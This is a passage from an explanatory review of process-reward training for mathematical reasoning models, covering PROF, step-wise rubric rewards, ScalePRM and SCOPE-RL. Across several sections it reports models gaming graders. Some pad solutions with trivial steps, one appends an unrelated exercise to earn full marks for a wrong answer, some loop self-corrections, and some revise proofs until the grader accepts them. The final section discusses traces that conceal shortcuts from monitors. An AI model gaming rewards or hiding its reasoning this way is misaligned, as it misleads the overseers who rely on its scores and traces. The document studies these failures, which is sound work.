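2. The process reward model scores each step, and PROF averages the scores. It marks down right answers written as a single step or as a very long series of steps.
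3. PROF separates right answers from wrong ones and ranks each group.
4. It keeps the right answers with the highest averages. One version, PROF-BOTH, keeps the wrong answers with the lowest averages, and another, PROF-POS, picks wrong answers at random.

PROF keeps the numbers of right and wrong solutions as equal as possible. If six of eight solutions are right and training uses four, it keeps two right and two wrong. If seven are right, it keeps three right and one wrong. Ranking all eight together worked worse, probably because wrong solutions often contain several correct steps that raise their average scores.

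The researchers compared PROF with ordinary GRPO and with a blended reward that adds the average step score to the final-answer reward. These are average accuracies on five sets of mathematics problems:

| Model | GRPO | Blended reward | PROF-POS | PROF-BOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

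The blended reward did worse than a reward that ignored the steps. Models trained on it wrote longer and more repetitive solutions, which raised their average step scores. Filtering encourages this less, because a high step score only helps a solution get selected and doesn't increase its reward. It still encourages it somewhat, since solutions that the process reward model overrates are more likely to be selected.

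PROF also needs extra computation to write and score the solutions it discards. When Ye and colleagues matched the total computation, PROF still scored almost 2 points higher.

The gain in reasoning quality was small. Among correct answers from the 7-billion-parameter models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found flawed reasoning in 8% after GRPO and 6% after PROF. A Claude model had found flaws in 26% of the base model's correct answers before either kind of training. The two samples may not be fully comparable, but ordinary final-answer training seems to have removed most of the flaws without any step scores.

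The filter was only moderately accurate. It dropped the lower-scoring half of the base model's right answers, which removed 66% of the flawed ones. Dropping half at random would remove 50%. The filter lowered the flawed share of the right answers from 26% to about 18%.

### Giving each step its own reward

In an earlier method, Rubrics as Rewards (RaR), a judge marks a whole response against a list of criteria, and every word gets the same credit. Xie and colleagues instead connect each criterion to a step. GPT-5 attempts each problem several times, then compares its right and wrong attempts and writes three types of criterion: suggestions for good practice, pitfalls to avoid, and bonuses for extras such as checking by another method.

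During training, a smaller judge model marks which criteria a solution meets and at which step. The suggestions are worth 0.8 in total, the pitfalls −1.0 and the bonuses 1.0, and each total is divided equally among the criteria of that type. With four suggestions and two pitfalls, meeting a suggestion adds 0.2 and falling into a pitfall subtracts 0.5.

The method then compares each step with the same-numbered step in other solutions. Suppose step 6 of the flawed rectangle solution scores −0.5 for dropping 2lw, while step 6 in three other solutions scores 0.2. The average is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.303, so the flawed step gets

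(−0.5 − 0.025) / 0.303 ≈ −1.73

Adding the solution's overall advantage of +1 gives −0.73, so training discourages the false equation even though the final answer is right. But comparing steps by number is crude, because step 6 might be the main idea in one solution and routine arithmetic in another.

Average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems rose from 68.96% with RaR to 72.53% for an 8-billion-parameter model, and from 73.06% to 75.81% for a 32-billion-parameter model. The evidence on reasoning quality comes from the smaller model's single attempt at each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems. Attempts with a right answer and no faulty step rose from 10 of 29 readable attempts (34.5%) to 14 of 30 (46.7%). Much of that rise came from extra right answers. Among attempts with right answers, the number with a faulty step fell from 2 of 12 to 0 of 14, but these samples are too small to support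 a firm conclusion.

The change is clearer in a larger sample of 960 responses. Xie and colleagues counted a response as looping if it contained more than 20 self-correction phrases, restarted at step 1, repeated its headings or duplicated over 10% of its paragraphs. With RaR, 48.1% of responses looped, compared with 26.5% with step-wise rewards. The average number of self-correction phrases rose from 0.9 before training to 25.4 with RaR and 14.8 with step-wise rewards.

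Xie and colleagues attribute the high RaR count to a reward for visible effort, which the model could earn by rechecking its work without improving the answer. They say their own design stops a solution from gaining by gaming the rubric, because rubric scores don't affect the average used for the final-answer part. But the design only limits the incentive to game the rubric. They add the step scores directly to the advantage, so a step that fools the judge still earns extra credit.

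### How easy steps raise an average

A model can also exploit the way a reward combines its step scores. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained graders without reference answers, using majority votes over repeated checks of each step. They then used the graders as rewards for a 7-billion-parameter model. One of their rewards was

R = 0.4 · (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 · verdict

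where the verdict is 1 if the grader accepts the whole solution and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is 0 if the output breaks certain format rules.

If a solution has n steps and e of them are wrong, adding m easy correct steps changes the average from 1 − e/n to

1 − e/(n + m)

A four-step solution with one wrong step has an average step score of 0.75. Adding six trivial steps raises the average to 0.90, although the wrong step is still there. If the grader accepts both versions, the reward is 0.90 for the original and 0.96 for the longer one.

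GRPO magnifies this small difference of 0.06. In a group with only these two solutions, the average is 0.93 and the standard deviation is 0.03, so their advantages are −1 and +1. Those are the advantages a wrong and a right answer would get from a final-answer reward. Once a model solves a problem reliably, padding can become the main source of differences in reward.

Rahman and colleagues saw this happen. In their example, the model had to find the sum of all bases b > 9 in which 17 divides 97, with both numbers written in base b. Early in training, it solved the problem in 19 steps. Later it took 39, including separate lines stating that 17 is a number in base b, that 97 is another, and that the next task is to convert them.

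The longer solution also contains a slip. After requiring b + 7 to be greater than 16, it lists 14 among the relevant values, then rules it out two lines later. One wrong step lowers the average by 1/39, or 2.6 percentage points, compared with 5.3 points in a 19-step solution.

The researchers tested several ways of using the same grader. The accuracies are averages over MATH-500 and two years of AIME.

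| Reward | How the model exploited it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's verdict on the whole solution | Added an unrelated problem it could solve, until format rules prevented this | 41.1% |
| Verdict plus average step score | Split simple operations into many steps | lowest of the four |
| Verdict, without credit for wrong steps in accepted solutions or blame for correct steps in rejected ones | Split steps, unless the reward penalised this | 44.0% |
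| Verdict plus step scores divided by the number of steps | Put everything in one step, unless the reward penalised this | 41.2% |

Rewarding answers that matched the reference gave 38.0%. The best design beat the verdict alone by about 3 points, but this lead is uncertain because the average includes two sets of only 30 problems.

The model responded to each reward as the arithmetic would predict. When step scores are averaged, extra correct steps dilute the effect of a wrong one. When each step's score is divided by the number of steps, a correct step in a ten-step solution gets 0.1, while a solution written as one correct step gets 1.0.

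The model also exploited a grader that ignored individual steps. In one case, it was asked how long a walk takes and answered 2.5 instead of 204. It then added an unrelated exercise, multiplying a small matrix by −½, and the grader gave the whole response full marks. Before the researchers added format rules, this kind of trick drove test accuracy to nearly zero while the training reward reached its maximum.

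### Five labels and a penalty for length

*SCOPE-RL* separates correct steps that move a solution forward from correct steps that merely fill space. A judge model splits each trace into steps and gives each step one of five labels:

- *useful*: contributes an idea that advances the solution;
- *mechanical*: carries out correct but routine work, such as expanding brackets;
- *redundant*: repeats something already established;
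- *reversion*: abandons or questions something that was correct;
- *error*: contains a mistake, even if the final answer is right.

A wrong answer gets no reward. For a right answer with N steps, the reward is

Q = u · (1 − 0.05m)(1 − 0.20d)(1 − 0.25v)(1 − 0.40e) / (1 + 0.5 ln(N + 1))

Here u, m, d, v and e are the shares of useful, mechanical, redundant, reversion and error steps. The denominator is a length penalty based on the number of steps instead of words. It grows slowly, so doubling a solution from 10 to 20 steps lowers the reward by about 13% if the shares stay the same.

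The trick from ScalePRM would fail here. If a solution has three useful steps and one error, adding six trivial calculations lowers the share of useful steps from 0.75 to 0.30. The judge also decides where steps begin and end, so the model can't easily reduce its step count by merging lines.

The penalties differ less in effect than in weight, because any label other than "useful" also lowers u. In a ten-step solution with nine useful steps, the reward before the length penalty is 0.896 if the tenth step is mechanical, 0.882 if it is redundant, 0.878 if it is a reversion and 0.864 if it is an error. The reward for a solution with a false equation is therefore only about 2% lower than for one with a repeated line, provided the final answer is right.

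This reward applies only in the second of two training stages. In the first stage, the model answers a chain of easier sub-questions before a hard problem and gets credit for each correct answer before its first mistake. If the first two of four sub-answers are right and the third is wrong, the reward is half of 2/4, or 0.25, even if the fourth is right.

These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on two collections of problems. Each cell gives the first collection, then the second.

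| Training | Accuracy | Useful steps | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer GRPO | 55.8% / 53.6% | 56.8% / 59.7% | 6,936 / 8,228 |
| Sub-question stage only | 65.9% / 62.4% | 60.7% / 61.9% | 6,948 / 6,245 |
| Both stages | 66.4% / 64.8% | 64.5% / 66.5% | 5,815 / 5,994 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the sub-questions. The step labels mainly made the working shorter and more useful. They also raised accuracy by 0.5 points on the first collection and 2.4 points on the second.

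The length penalty seems to work best with the labels. Training the same first-stage model with the labels but no length penalty gave 63.3% accuracy and 7,882 tokens. Penalizing only overlong responses gave 59.8% accuracy and 6,424 tokens. Telling the first-stage model to be concise produced the shortest responses, at 4,115 tokens, but reduced accuracy to 62.5%.

Three human experts compared 200 pairs of correct answers, one from the GRPO model and one from the fully trained model. By majority vote, they found the fully trained model's answer less redundant in 69% of pairs and more logically coherent in 59.5%.

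The judge's labels also matched human ones closely. Two experts labeled the steps in 50 traces as useful or not and agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.79. The judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.75. Agreement was much higher than on reasoning steps in *PRO-Step*, perhaps because everyone used the same detailed rubric and division into steps. But this judge measured the results, while a different model, which the experts did not test, supplied the training rewards.

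### Does penalising redundancy discourage useful checks?

A check that confirms an earlier result usually adds nothing new, so a judge could label it redundant, even though the model couldn't know in advance whether the check would find a mistake. "Reversion" has the same problem, since questioning a step counts against the model only if the step turns out to be right.

Under SCOPE-RL's correctness rule, a wrong answer gets zero reward, so a check that corrects it makes the reward positive. Whether this is enough to protect checking depends on how often checks succeed. Suppose a solution has nine useful steps and the model adds one check that the judge labels redundant. The reward for a right answer falls from 0.465 to 0.401, or about 14%. If the model would be right 80% of the time without the check, adding it increases the average reward only if accuracy rises above about 93%. A check that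 raised accuracy to 90% would lower the average reward even though more answers would be right.

One problem in the paper shows the kind of useful checking that could be lost in training. It asks for the degree of a polynomial written as a sum of three fractions. The GRPO-trained model first decided that the sum was x², with degree 2, but then tried particular numbers, got 1, and realised that the polynomial was constant, with degree 0. After both stages of SCOPE-RL training, the model derived the constant directly and still ended with a quick numerical check, so the training did not eliminate checking altogether.

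Another result is weak evidence that the second stage has a drawback. On one set of 15 AIME problems, the model solved 14 at least once in 128 attempts after the first stage but only 12 after the second. *SCOPE-RL* attributes this to a loss of variety in the solutions. Nobody measured whether the model made fewer successful checks.

Rewarding checks has its own risk, as the looping in RaR shows. A narrower penalty could apply only to what ARBOR defines as redundant re-verification: checking a result again when nothing it depends on has changed. It would not penalize the first check of a result.

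### Revising a proof until the grader accepts it

A model can learn to satisfy a grader within a single attempt, without any training. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes how a model that revises a proof in response to a grader's comments can produce a flawed proof that the grader accepts.

The rectangle solution shows how this could happen. Suppose the grader objects that step 6 contradicts step 7. The solver replaces step 6 with "By a standard identity for rectangles, l² + w² = 89." The contradiction is gone and the equation is true, but no such identity exists and the solver still hasn't derived the result. If the grader then asks for a clearer explanation, the solver may write a longer paragraph that still lacks the derivation.

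Repeated attempts make this more likely even if the grader is fairly good. Suppose it rejects a flawed proof 90% of the time, and each revision leaves a flaw and gets an independent verdict. The chance that it accepts at least one of ten flawed versions is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

A grader can be much less accurate on proofs revised to answer its objections than on first drafts, even though real verdicts aren't independent and some comments help the solver fix the proof.

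### Should training grade reasoning traces?

Some developers avoid the problem by not showing the trace to the grader. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI stated that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought.

The case for such a rule starts with oversight, because a person or a monitoring program may read a trace to check whether a model is guessing, copying a leaked answer or exploiting a faulty test. If training also rewards traces that look good, a model may learn to leave out evidence of this behavior and write a derivation that looks sound instead. Its traces would then score higher even though they describe less accurately how it reached its answers.

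Two of the experiments above show part of this process, in which the model wrote text because the grader scored it highly. Training with RaR's rewards led to 25 self-correction phrases per response, and training on the average in ScalePRM led to lines with almost no content. These effects were easy to see, but a well-written trace that conceals a shortcut would be much harder to detect, and none of the four training studies tests for it.

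Advocates of process rewards reply that grading only the answer also shapes the trace, because it rewards faulty reasoning whenever the answer happens to be right. Ye and colleagues argue that improving the reasoning, and not just the number of right answers, requires some form of process supervision. They also present PROF as a way to make traces more faithful and easier to interpret. PROF's filter and SCOPE-RL's correctness rule are both meant to keep the benefits of step scores while reducing the risk of gaming.

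The evidence supports this reply only in part. PROF reduced the share of right answers whose reasoning had a visible flaw, such as a logical or arithmetic error, from 8% to 6%, a small improvement in the written reasoning. But the judge read only the text, so the result doesn't show whether the written reasoning causally influenced the answer. To answer the objection, researchers would have to run tests such as early answering before and after training.

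The two sides also have different texts in mind. Xie and colleagues trained models with their separate thinking mode switched off, so their method grades numbered steps that are close to a written solution. A developer could score these steps and still hide the reasoning trace from the grader. Training on the scores might still affect the trace, because the same model writes both texts and habits learned in one could carry over to the other. This approach would also do little to make wasteful traces shorter, although a developer could penalise their length without having a grader read them.
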